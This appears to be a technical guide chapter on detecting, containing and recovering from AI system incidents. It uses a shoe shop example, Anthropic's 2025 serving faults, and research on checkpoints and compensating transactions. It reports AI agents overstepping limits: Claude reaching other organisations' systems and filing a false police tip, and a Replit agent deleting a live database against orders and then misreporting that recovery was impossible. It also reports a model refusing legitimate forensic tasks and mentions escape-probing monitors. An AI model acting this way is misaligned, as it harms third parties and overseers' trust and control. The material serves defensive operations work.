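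An unchanged model can also fail the test when its settings change. A neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit made some models fail often, and an instruction about answer style made DeepSeek's model fail almost every time. Editing a hidden prompt can therefore trigger the same alarm as swapping the model.

If the model is open-weight, an operator can run its own copy as the reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer from the interface and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt, then ranks the interface's answer among them by the local model's probabilities. If the two models match, all ranks should be equally common. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Ordinary-looking prompts make this harder.

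### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, and the company's own tests missed them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected far more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock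 and was less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

On 25 August, Anthropic engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, or generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic does not report what share of requests it affected.

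The last fault came from an attempted repair. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August, its engineers rewrote the token-selection code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again does not say what share of requests was affected.

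Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the reports became more frequent and persistent. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints spiked on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the spike with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls also limited which conversations they could read.

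Before the faults, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. It says these evaluations were too noisy, and that they missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault would also have been hard to detect from outside. If misrouted requests passed 80% of tests instead of 95%, the canary formula implies that noticing the fault would have taken about 630,000 runs when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about 1,800 when 16% were. The cheap interface tests would probably have missed it at the 0.8% share, because fifteen random requests had only an 11% chance of including one that went to a wrong server.

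Anthropic could have found the same drop with about 60 runs sent directly to the misconfigured servers. Providers should therefore run their tests on each group of servers separately, which their customers usually can't do.

Engineers rolled back the corrupted TPU configuration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI until 16 September, and took longer to reach Bedrock. They reversed the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log on its status page, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

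Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, added a test for unexpected characters, and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy.

These measures did not prevent a similar episode in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write less. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. All three changes were in the product built around the model, so an audit of the model's interface would not have detected them. Users' reports led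 to the discovery in both years, which suggests that operators should count complaints by date and topic as carefully as failed canaries.

### Sudden change and gradual drift

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, addresses whether a change in a model's behaviour calls for an ordinary investigation or a security one. A working draft of its monitoring chapter, *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, would require organisations to distinguish "sudden unexplained behavioral shifts" from "gradual expected operational drift" and to define a path for escalating the sudden shifts to security. This requirement is at level 3, which OWASP intends for critical infrastructure and other high-assurance systems. An organisation that follows OWASP's advice to reach at least level 2 could therefore leave it out, although it takes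 little effort to meet.

The shop can plot the daily results to see whether a change was sudden (a step) or gradual (a slope). The last day the CUSUM total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. An engineer compares that date with the records of prompt versions, document uploads, filter settings, model versions and the provider's notices. A recorded change near that date is only a possible cause until she reverses it on a copy of the system and sees the old behaviour return.

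Running the tests on different parts of the system helps locate the cause of a change. If the canaries fail more often but the hosted model's fingerprint is unchanged, the cause is probably in the shop's own prompt, documents, memory or filters. If the fingerprint has changed too, the shop should ask the provider. If only the scores from live traffic have changed, the customers or their questions are probably different.

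A sudden change in behaviour should go to the security team if nobody can explain it within a time limit set in advance, perhaps an hour for an agent that issues refunds and a day for a chatbot that only answers questions. The explanation has to identify an authorised person responsible for the change. For example, knowing that somebody edited the prompt at 16:20 is not enough if nobody at the company admits to the edit.

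Operators should report some signs to the security team immediately, before running a statistical test. These include a live system prompt whose fingerprint doesn't match the approved version, and a canary request that the assistant used to refuse every time but now repeatedly fulfils.

An attacker with access to the supplier form could also cause gradual drift by planting one slightly false document a week. If the shop recalculates its normal failure rate from the most recent month, each small deterioration raises that rate and the running total never reaches the threshold. OWASP's draft calls for documented, version-controlled baselines. The shop should keep the baseline from the day it approved the system and replace it only after someone has found out why the results changed.

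## Judging an alarm and stopping the harm

When an alarm goes off at the shoe shop, the engineer on duty has to act before she knows the cause. She should first check whether the harm is still going on, because that determines how long she can spend on everything else. Then she needs a rough idea of whether the alarm is real, whether it comes from an attack or a malfunction, and which customers are affected.

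### The first few minutes

Suppose the alarm concerns unusual refunds issued by the shop's agent. The engineer opens the newest tool calls, not the ones that set off the alarm. If the agent sent money to an unfamiliar card two minutes ago, she should stop the refunds and investigate afterwards. If the last odd refund went out on Sunday, she has time to investigate first, though she should check that no scheduled task or stored memory will start the refunds again.

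To judge whether the alarm is real, she reads the record behind it and confirms that the money left, since a filter may have blocked the refund. She asks whether a colleague was running a test. Then she looks for evidence that doesn't come from the same detector, such as refunds with no matching parcel in the warehouse records.

Suppose one in five alarms of this kind has turned out to be real, and the warehouse records show missing parcels in 90% of real incidents and 10% of false alarms. Finding missing parcels raises the probability of a real incident from 20% to 69%, while finding none lowers it to just under 3%.

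She usually can't tell an attack from a malfunction this early, because the tests that separate them take hundreds of runs. The difference matters mainly because an attacker may hold stolen passwords and may react when the shop blocks something. Until she knows, she should assume an attack when deciding how to handle passwords and evidence. An edit by an unrecognised account, or data going to a new address, makes an attack more likely. CoSAI suggests asking whether anyone got past the guardrails or altered a prompt, and whether the output contained sensitive data that an attacker could collect.

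The first count of the people harmed is often too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search, carried out by an AI agent, missed some other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic's staff found these in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

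Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found no other incidents as severe as the four. An operator can copy the method on a smaller scale by running a simple scan on every record and carefully reviewing the ones it flags.

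### A severity scale

A severity scale lets the engineer decide quickly whom to wake and how soon to act. CoSAI names several criteria: how much of the system and how many people the incident affects, its effect on customers or patients, and whether it has legal consequences, such as a reporting deadline. CoSAI doesn't arrange these criteria into levels, so each operator has to define their own. The shoe shop might use the scale below, in which an incident reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's criteria.

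| Level | Criteria | Example | When to start containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Danger to health; continuing harm that nobody can reverse; an attacker controls a tool or a password | The agent is emailing customers' addresses to an unknown domain | Immediately, without asking anyone |
| High | Continuing harm to more than 100 people or above $10,000; signs of tampering | The assistant promises free returns because of a planted document | Within 15 minutes |
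| Moderate | Harm to a few people, or harm that has already stopped | A dozen customers received the wrong delivery date | The same day |
| Low | No harm so far and no sign of an attack | Slightly more canary prompts fail than usual | The next working day |

The severity level describes how bad the incident would be if the alarm were real, and the engineer estimates the probability separately. If she lowered the level whenever she had doubts, an unlikely but dangerous incident would join the same queue as a late delivery. She should also revise the level as she learns more. For example, she would raise the false promises from High to Critical if she found that the person who planted the document also had the password to the order system.

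### Containment measures, from narrow to broad

CoSAI matches its containment measures to five types of system.

| Type of system | CoSAI's containment measures |
|---|---|
| Basic language model | Validate inputs, reduce the temperature, filter content |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history |
| Model with a document store | Quarantine data sources, validate retrieved documents |
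| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that permissions are as narrow as possible |
| Agent with a document store | Combine the measures above, with attention to the connections between components |

Lowering the temperature makes the model's choice of words less random, but it may not prevent false statements. It may help if the model rarely gives the false answer. But with the planted returns policy, 79% of answers contained the promise, and a lower temperature would probably have raised that figure.

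For any type of system, CoSAI also lists emergency prompt filters, request rate limits, blocks on users or network addresses, and component isolation. The next table arranges the main options from narrowest to broadest. Its last column assumes responders have not yet copied the evidence.

| Measure | What keeps running | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The whole service, for everyone else | Chances to watch what the attacker does next |
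| Filter a pattern | Everything except matching requests or answers | The blocked text, if the filter does not log it |
| Quarantine a document | Answers that draw on other documents | The planted text and the state of the index, if someone deletes the file instead of moving it |
| Clear a memory | The assistant, without what it had stored about the customer | The planted entry and the time it was written |
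| Disable a tool | Conversation and all other tools | The state of half-finished tasks |
| Revoke credentials | Anything that doesn't use them | Open sessions, and logs that the responders can read only with those credentials |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | A basic service, such as fixed answers or human staff | The faulty configuration, if the fallback overwrites it |
| Shut down | Only what runs outside the system | Working memory, temporary files and sometimes recent logs |

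Blocking an account helps when one person causes the harm, but not when a planted document misleads every customer. A determined attacker can also open another account.

A filter takes minutes to install. The shop could block any answer that contains "returns are free", but the model may write "you won't pay postage" instead. A broader filter would also block correct answers about faulty shoes. Filters are most useful as a stopgap until somebody finds the source of the error.

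Quarantining a document removes the source, but open conversations in which the model already retrieved it still contain the passage, so those customers may keep getting the promise. The shop should end those conversations or remove the passage from their history.

The shop can clear anything from a single memory entry to every customer's history. If it knows when the attack began, it can hide the entries written since then and keep the shoe sizes recorded earlier. Otherwise it can stop the whole service from reading memory, which leaves the entries in place for investigators.

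Disabling a tool and revoking its credentials are easy to confuse. If the shop removes the refund tool from the agent's list, the agent can no longer issue refunds, but a thief who has copied the tool's access key still can. Revoking the key stops both. It also stops every other program that shares the key, so an operator should give each agent its own key.

A fallback keeps customers from seeing a blank screen, but an older model would read the same planted document and repeat the same promise. Human staff would not repeat it, but they may not have enough time to answer the requests. If the shop receives 10,000 requests a day and 10% are about returns, answering those at four minutes each would take about 67 staff hours a day.

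Work that an agent started can continue even after a full shutdown. The agent may have put emails in another company's sending queue or scheduled a job on a different server. Responders have to stop these separately, and dealing with completed actions is a different problem.

After any of these measures, somebody has to check that the harm has stopped. If 2% of outputs were harmful, about 150 clean outputs in a row would show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. A service with 10,000 requests an hour produces that many in under a minute. If a measure stopped only 90% of the harm, 0.2% of outputs would still be harmful, and detecting this with the same confidence would take about 1,500 outputs, or nine minutes.

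### Choosing when the alarm may be false

Responders can compare the measures by their expected cost per hour:

expected cost = c + p(1 − r)H

Here c is the hourly cost of the measure, p is the probability that the alarm is real, r is the share of the harm that the measure removes, and H is the hourly harm in a real incident. Suppose a retailer much larger than the shoe shop gets an alarm that is 20% likely to be real. A real incident would cost $50,000 an hour. An outage costs $8,000 an hour. Disabling the refund tool costs $1,000 an hour and removes 90% of the harm.

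| Action | Cost of the action | Expected harm | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and investigate | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Shut down | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Disable the refund tool | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Although the alarm is probably false, shutting down is better than waiting, and disabling the tool is better than either. With these figures, shutting down costs less than waiting when the probability that the alarm is real is above 16%, and disabling the tool costs less than waiting when it is above about 2.2%. If a second check came back clean and lowered the probability to just under 3%, a retailer would still save a little by leaving the tool off.

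The 20% is a rough estimate. If it comes from four real incidents among the last twenty alarms, the probability could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Waiting would cost less than shutting down at 6%, but almost three times as much at 44%. Disabling the tool costs the least across that whole range, so the responders can do it without settling the probability first.

The 90% figure is the most likely to mislead them, because it assumes that they have picked the right tool. Suppose there is an even chance that the harm comes by another route and that disabling the tool does nothing. Disabling it then removes 45% of the harm on average and costs $6,500 an hour in total, still less than a shutdown. But a shutdown becomes cheaper once the probability of a real incident passes about 25%. If a second check raised that probability to 69%, disabling the tool would cost about $20,000 an hour,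 compared with $8,000 for a shutdown. The retailer should therefore disable the tool at once and shut down if the next check confirms the incident before anyone has found the route.

Restarting also takes time. If the retailer needs an hour to investigate and another to restart, shutting down for a false alarm costs $16,000, and at 20% waiting for the result becomes cheaper than shutting down. An operator that has practised restarting loses less time, so it can justify shutting down on weaker evidence.

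The formula works for refunds and lost sales because somebody can put a price on them, but it is a poor guide when the system may be giving dangerous medical advice or publishing private records. The severity scale should then override the formula, and the person on duty should stop the harm without calculating anything first.

### What delay costs

Suppose the same retailer handles 10,000 requests an hour and 2% of the outputs are harmful. If its staff take five hours to notice the problem and two more to contain it, they have 1,400 harmful outputs to trace among 70,000. A search that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return 1,330 harmful outputs and 686 harmless ones. It would miss the other 70 harmful outputs, so the retailer would not contact the customers who received them. If staff noticed the problem in one hour instead of five, there would be 600 harmful outputs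 instead of 1,400.

When an agent acts on somebody else's system, its operator may be the only one who knows something is wrong. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and reaching restricted data. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

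In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia's police through a website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later, on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip.

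The actual harm was small because the tip was marked as spam, which Anthropic didn't control. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those 81 days on a false lead. So an operator should grade such an incident by the harm it could do, and warn the other organisation as soon as it can identify the false entry, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent made it.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a review of transcripts that began in July uncovered most of the cases. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring software reliably catches the behaviour. In the terms used above, it disabled one tool everywhere. This stops tests that grade Claude on real online tasks, but not those that need no internet.

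Anthropic also set a condition for lifting the suspension, which makes it harder to restore access merely because the restriction has become inconvenient. The condition still needs a good test. Anthropic says the new software blocked every case in its report, but it already knew about those cases. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how many clean runs would show that the software works.

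### Automatic or human-approved shutdown

An agent that makes a tool call every two seconds can make 600 calls in the twenty minutes somebody spends finding the right manager. Stopping the agent automatically avoids that delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's tests that flags a model when it aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

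A false alarm does little harm here because only the one task ends. Shutting down a whole service is a bigger decision, which CoSAI assigns to people in its table of roles. The incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries it out. The commander consults the legal and compliance staff and informs the communications staff. At night, that consultation could take longer than the repair, so the lawyers should agree beforehand on when the commander can act without it.

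The cost formula also applies to automatic stops, because an automatic stop puts the measure in place during the minutes a person would need to decide. With the retailer's figures, an automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if more than 16% of the alarms that trigger it are real. Automatically disabling the refund tool is worthwhile only if more than 2.2% are real.

Many detectors fall far short of this. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, fewer than 1% of the first detector's alarms were real. A second stage raised this to about 46% but still left 186 alarms a day. If each one stopped the service for twenty minutes, the stops would add up to 62 hours a day. An alarm about one request should therefore stop only the session it came from. To stop a tool or the whole service automatically, an operator needs a signal about the system as a whole, such as total refunds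 per hour.

An attacker who learns which messages trigger an automatic shutdown can also use them to take the shop offline on its busiest day, without breaking into anything. Limiting the shutdown to the sender's own session removes most of this risk.

People often approve what software puts in front of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, and a tired commander may likewise approve a request to keep the service running. The operator can reduce this risk by having the software act when nobody decides. The software disables the refund tool automatically and pages the commander. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes and refunds are still going out, it shuts the agent down. A person then has to approve the restart, when there is more time to think.

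### AI agents as investigators

An operator without security staff on duty at night may want an AI agent to start the investigation. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten cloud servers that the researchers had set up and broken into. These were ordinary servers, like one that might hold the shop's document store, not AI systems. For each server, the model received a copy of the disk and the alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to report what the attacker had done, list the server's weaknesses and write a clean-up plan. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions were of a kind that triggers alerts, so the model had to find traces of the others on the disk.

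Security experts drew up 280 checkpoints. At each one, a model could earn three points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying its cause) and two for planning (proposing a fix that was correct and complete). Three language models graded the reports, and their scores closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints. The table shows some results as percentages of the available points.

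| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on one of the servers, so its averages cover the other nine. Opus 4.6 averaged 77.9 and 57.6 on those nine, so Opus 4.7's lead in planning does not come from skipping a hard case. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

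No model managed to find everything on any server and plan a fix for all of it. The models were good at finding malicious files and processes, averaging 75.4%. They did worse, at 58.8%, on the mechanisms that let an attacker survive a restart or a clean-up, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls the malware. A conventional scanner managed only 2.1% on these mechanisms, so an agent can add a lot to an operator's existing tools.

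The models' clean-up plans tended to stop after the obvious first step, such as killing the malicious process or deleting the file, and omit changing the stolen passwords or blocking the attacker's outgoing connection. Wang and colleagues also found that the models rarely recommended checking whether a fix had worked or whether the server's normal services still ran. An operator who followed such a plan could declare the incident over while the attacker still had a way in.

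Part of the problem was that the models lacked a routine. The researchers gave some models written instructions based on how a professional response team investigates and organises repairs. The instructions contained no information about the ten servers. With them, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score on another server fell by 12 percentage points, probably because the model stopped searching after the last listed category.

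An operator can use such an agent to collect evidence and draft a plan, but should require a test for every fix and have a person check the plan for omissions. The operator should also try the agent on a compromised test machine before relying on it, because the agent may refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in every attempt on the server infected with a self-spreading software package and produced no report.

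## Undoing what an agent has done

Disabling the refund tool stops the shoe shop's agent from sending more money, but it doesn't recover the refunds already in customers' accounts. The order database may also have wrong entries, and the agent's memory may still contain the false information that led to the refunds. The engineer therefore has to deal separately with the agent's context and memory, the files and databases it can change, and its effects outside the shop.

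Resetting an agent does not undo the changes it has made to other systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Clearing the agent's memory would have removed its belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

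The shop can roll back some of these changes but can only compensate for others, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one.

| What the agent did | Can the shop roll it back? | What it can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stored a false belief in its memory | Yes, from a saved copy | Delete the entry |
| Overwrote a file | Yes, if the software copied the file first | Write the file again |
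| Changed a customer's address | Yes, if a backup or log has the old one | Ask the customer |
| Refunded the wrong card | No | Ask for the money back |
| Ordered stock from a supplier | No | Cancel the order or return the shoes |
| Emailed a false promise | No | Send a correction |
| Leaked a password | No | Change it, which makes the leaked one useless |
| Leaked a customer's medical details | No | Warn the customer and ask the recipient to delete them, though neither makes the details secret again |

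An operator can make some of these effects reversible by delaying them. If the agent's emails wait in an outbox for ten minutes, the shop can delete a bad one before anybody reads it.

Researchers have studied recovery far less than storage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving the information and only 27 included any rollback mechanism. The figure of 27 is a rough estimate, because when a second person labelled a sample, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. It also combines works on restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The last of these is the rarest, according to the survey. None of the works reported how often recovery from corrupted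 data succeeded or what resources it required.

### Checkpoint and restore

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and a restore loads that copy. Agent software varies a lot in what it saves. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks on each of five systems. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for problems that could change the task's outcome. The table gives the share of runs with each of two such problems, calculated from their counts.

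| System | What a checkpoint contains | Something important was missing | The restored parts didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, results so far, pending steps | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI | Agents' memory, task progress and outputs | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes | Project files; a restore also removes the latest turn of the conversation | 73% | 69% |
| Cline | Project files and task history, which users can restore separately | 82% | 72% |
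| E2B | All files and running programs in the agent's sandbox | 0% | 0% |

Restoring parts of an agent's state from different times can be dangerous, even if each part is a faithful copy. Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Someone then restores the files from before the clean-up but keeps the agent's later conversation. The agent now has infected files and a genuine record of a clean scan, so it may release the malware.

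E2B avoided both problems because it copies the whole sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. It makes a copy only when a developer's code requests one, and the researchers requested one after every tool call. An operator that makes copies less often would lose more work when restoring one.

Full copies have been too slow to take that often. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.07 seconds for an E2B checkpoint in *DeltaBox*, or almost a minute over fifty actions. Their research prototype saves only what has changed. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top for new changes, so a rollback only switches layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen process that shares its memory with the live one until either changes. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds and runs while the agent is already waiting for the language model. A rollback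 takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for E2B.

Low-overhead checkpoints can be taken often, so an engineer responding to an incident is more likely to have one from just before the bad action. Saving half a second on the restore itself makes little difference to her if she has already spent an hour on the incident. Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on programming tasks and for training agents, not on live incidents, and it does not undo changes to remote databases or other outside services.

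Choosing the right checkpoint is harder than loading it. In November, Wang and colleagues reported that in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible much later. In a 50-step run, the error would enter around step 9, so a checkpoint from step 40 would normally contain it too.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated it. A language model labelled these runs, and the researchers have not yet had people check a sample. The runs contained almost no actions that affected outside systems, so the study can't show how often a restore would leave a wrong payment or email uncorrected.

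*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the repetition problem by giving the restored agent a note about what went wrong. The research system saves the agent's context and files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes the note. The system then restores both context and files and adds the note to the context. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it carried on after errors and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers also continued 50 failed runs both ways. Of these, 4 succeeded when the agent carried on and 15 succeeded with AgentRewind.

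An incomplete rewind can be worse than none. Success fell to 51.2% without the note and to 43.9% without restoring the files, both lower than when the agent carried on without rewinding. Resetting an agent's conversation but leaving its half-changed files in place may therefore be worse than letting it continue.

These gains probably overstate what an operator would get. Zhuang and colleagues assembled the 82 tasks themselves, and an automatic checker reported the first error to the agent each time it submitted its work. Operators have no such checker for most of what their agents do. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

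### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

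Lemkin asked whether the data could be restored. The agent told him that a rollback would not work and that the database versions were gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable. He said Replit had backups that let customers restore a whole project with one click, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code would no longer work on customers' data. It also started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

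If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could restore in minutes. It would be just as harmful if an agent wrongly reported that a backup existed, because an operator might then let it take a risk. Only a trial restore can show whether the data is recoverable. The engineer should load the backup into a separate copy of the database and count the records. Using a separate copy prevents a failed attempt from damaging whatever is left of the live database.

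### Compensation in reverse order

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. This works badly for tasks that take a long time or involve other companies, because other work may have to wait until the transaction finishes. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a "saga" of short ones, each paired with a step that offsets it. If steps T₁ to Tₖ have succeeded and the next one fails, the system runs the compensating steps backwards:

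T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the shop's agent is exchanging a pair of shoes. It reserves the new pair, charges the customer the $20 difference and tries to book a courier, but the booking fails. The shop refunds the $20 and then releases the reservation. If it released the reservation first, somebody else could buy the shoes while the first customer was still owed the refund.

For an agent, the procedure could look like this:

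1. Before each action, write the action, its inputs, a request identifier and its compensating action to a log that a restore cannot erase.
2. Carry out the action and log the result.
3. After a failure, ask the outside service whether the unfinished action took effect. If it did, add it to the completed ones.
4. Go through the completed actions from last to first. Run each compensating action with its own identifier, and mark it as done.
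5. If a compensating action fails, retry it. If it keeps failing, stop and give a person the list of what remains.

The recovery can crash too, and without the identifiers in step 4, the shop might then refund the $20 twice. An action that nobody can compensate, such as a confirmation email, should come last, after everything that could fail has succeeded.

A developer can write the compensating steps, which undo earlier actions, in advance for an ordinary program because the order of its actions is fixed, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes a research implementation that logs every tool call and works out the reverse order afterwards. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it undoes everything and reports to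 the agent what it has undone. It takes the compensating tools from the developer's settings or the tools' descriptions, and queries a language model if neither lists one.

The researchers compared RAC with an ordinary LangGraph agent, the same agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The table shows successes out of three attempts on this and two other tests in which the task description didn't mention the fault.

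| Test | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four approaches failed every attempt at the booking test, while the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to say much about any of these results.

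The larger tests used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, where an agent could also succeed by passing a difficult case to a person. RAC raised the success rate from 82% to 97% on the airline tasks and from 45% to 99% on the telephone tasks. SagaLLM did about as well on both. RAC's main advantage over SagaLLM was that it used far less computation on most of the harder planning tasks, though Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it.

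RAC assumes that an action had no side effects if it finds no compensating tool, a flaw that operators should not copy. No tool can unsend an email, so RAC could report a complete rollback even though a customer has received a false promise. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because an agent that stopped at every action without a compensating tool couldn't even print text. The shop could instead label each tool as read-only, reversible, compensable or none of these, and have the software call a person when it needs to undo an action by a tool in the last group.

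### A payment made twice

A restore can cause new harm if the agent repeats an action that has already taken effect. Suppose the shop's agent has permission to pay a supplier's $500 invoice and gives each payment a random reference so that the bank can recognise duplicates.

| Event | The agent's state | The bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| The software saves a checkpoint | Invoice approved, not paid | No payment |
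| The agent pays $500 with reference A41 | Invoice paid | A41, $500 |
| The agent crashes, and the software restores the checkpoint | Invoice approved, not paid | A41, $500 |
| The agent pays $500 with reference C88 | Invoice paid | A41, $500; C88, $500 |

After a restore, a conventional program would normally send the same request again with its saved reference, and the bank would reject the duplicate. The agent writes a new request, and the bank has no reason to connect it with the old one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case like this in *ACRFence*, using a simulated bank and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, a small open model. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

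The supplier may have caused the crash deliberately. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the supplier runs a service that confirms receipts, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent just after the payment. Each further crash can produce another payment, so operators should treat repeated crashes after payments to the same supplier as a possible attack.

To prevent the second payment, the shop should have ordinary software, not the model, choose the identifier. When a manager approves invoice 7731, the software creates one identifier for the payment and stores it in a log that the restore does not touch. It marks the payment as pending before sending the request and as paid when the bank confirms it. After a restore, the software checks the log for the invoice before it lets the agent pay. If the payment is marked as paid, the software returns the stored receipt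 without contacting the bank. If it is still pending, the software resends the original request with the same identifier, and the bank returns the result of the first payment.

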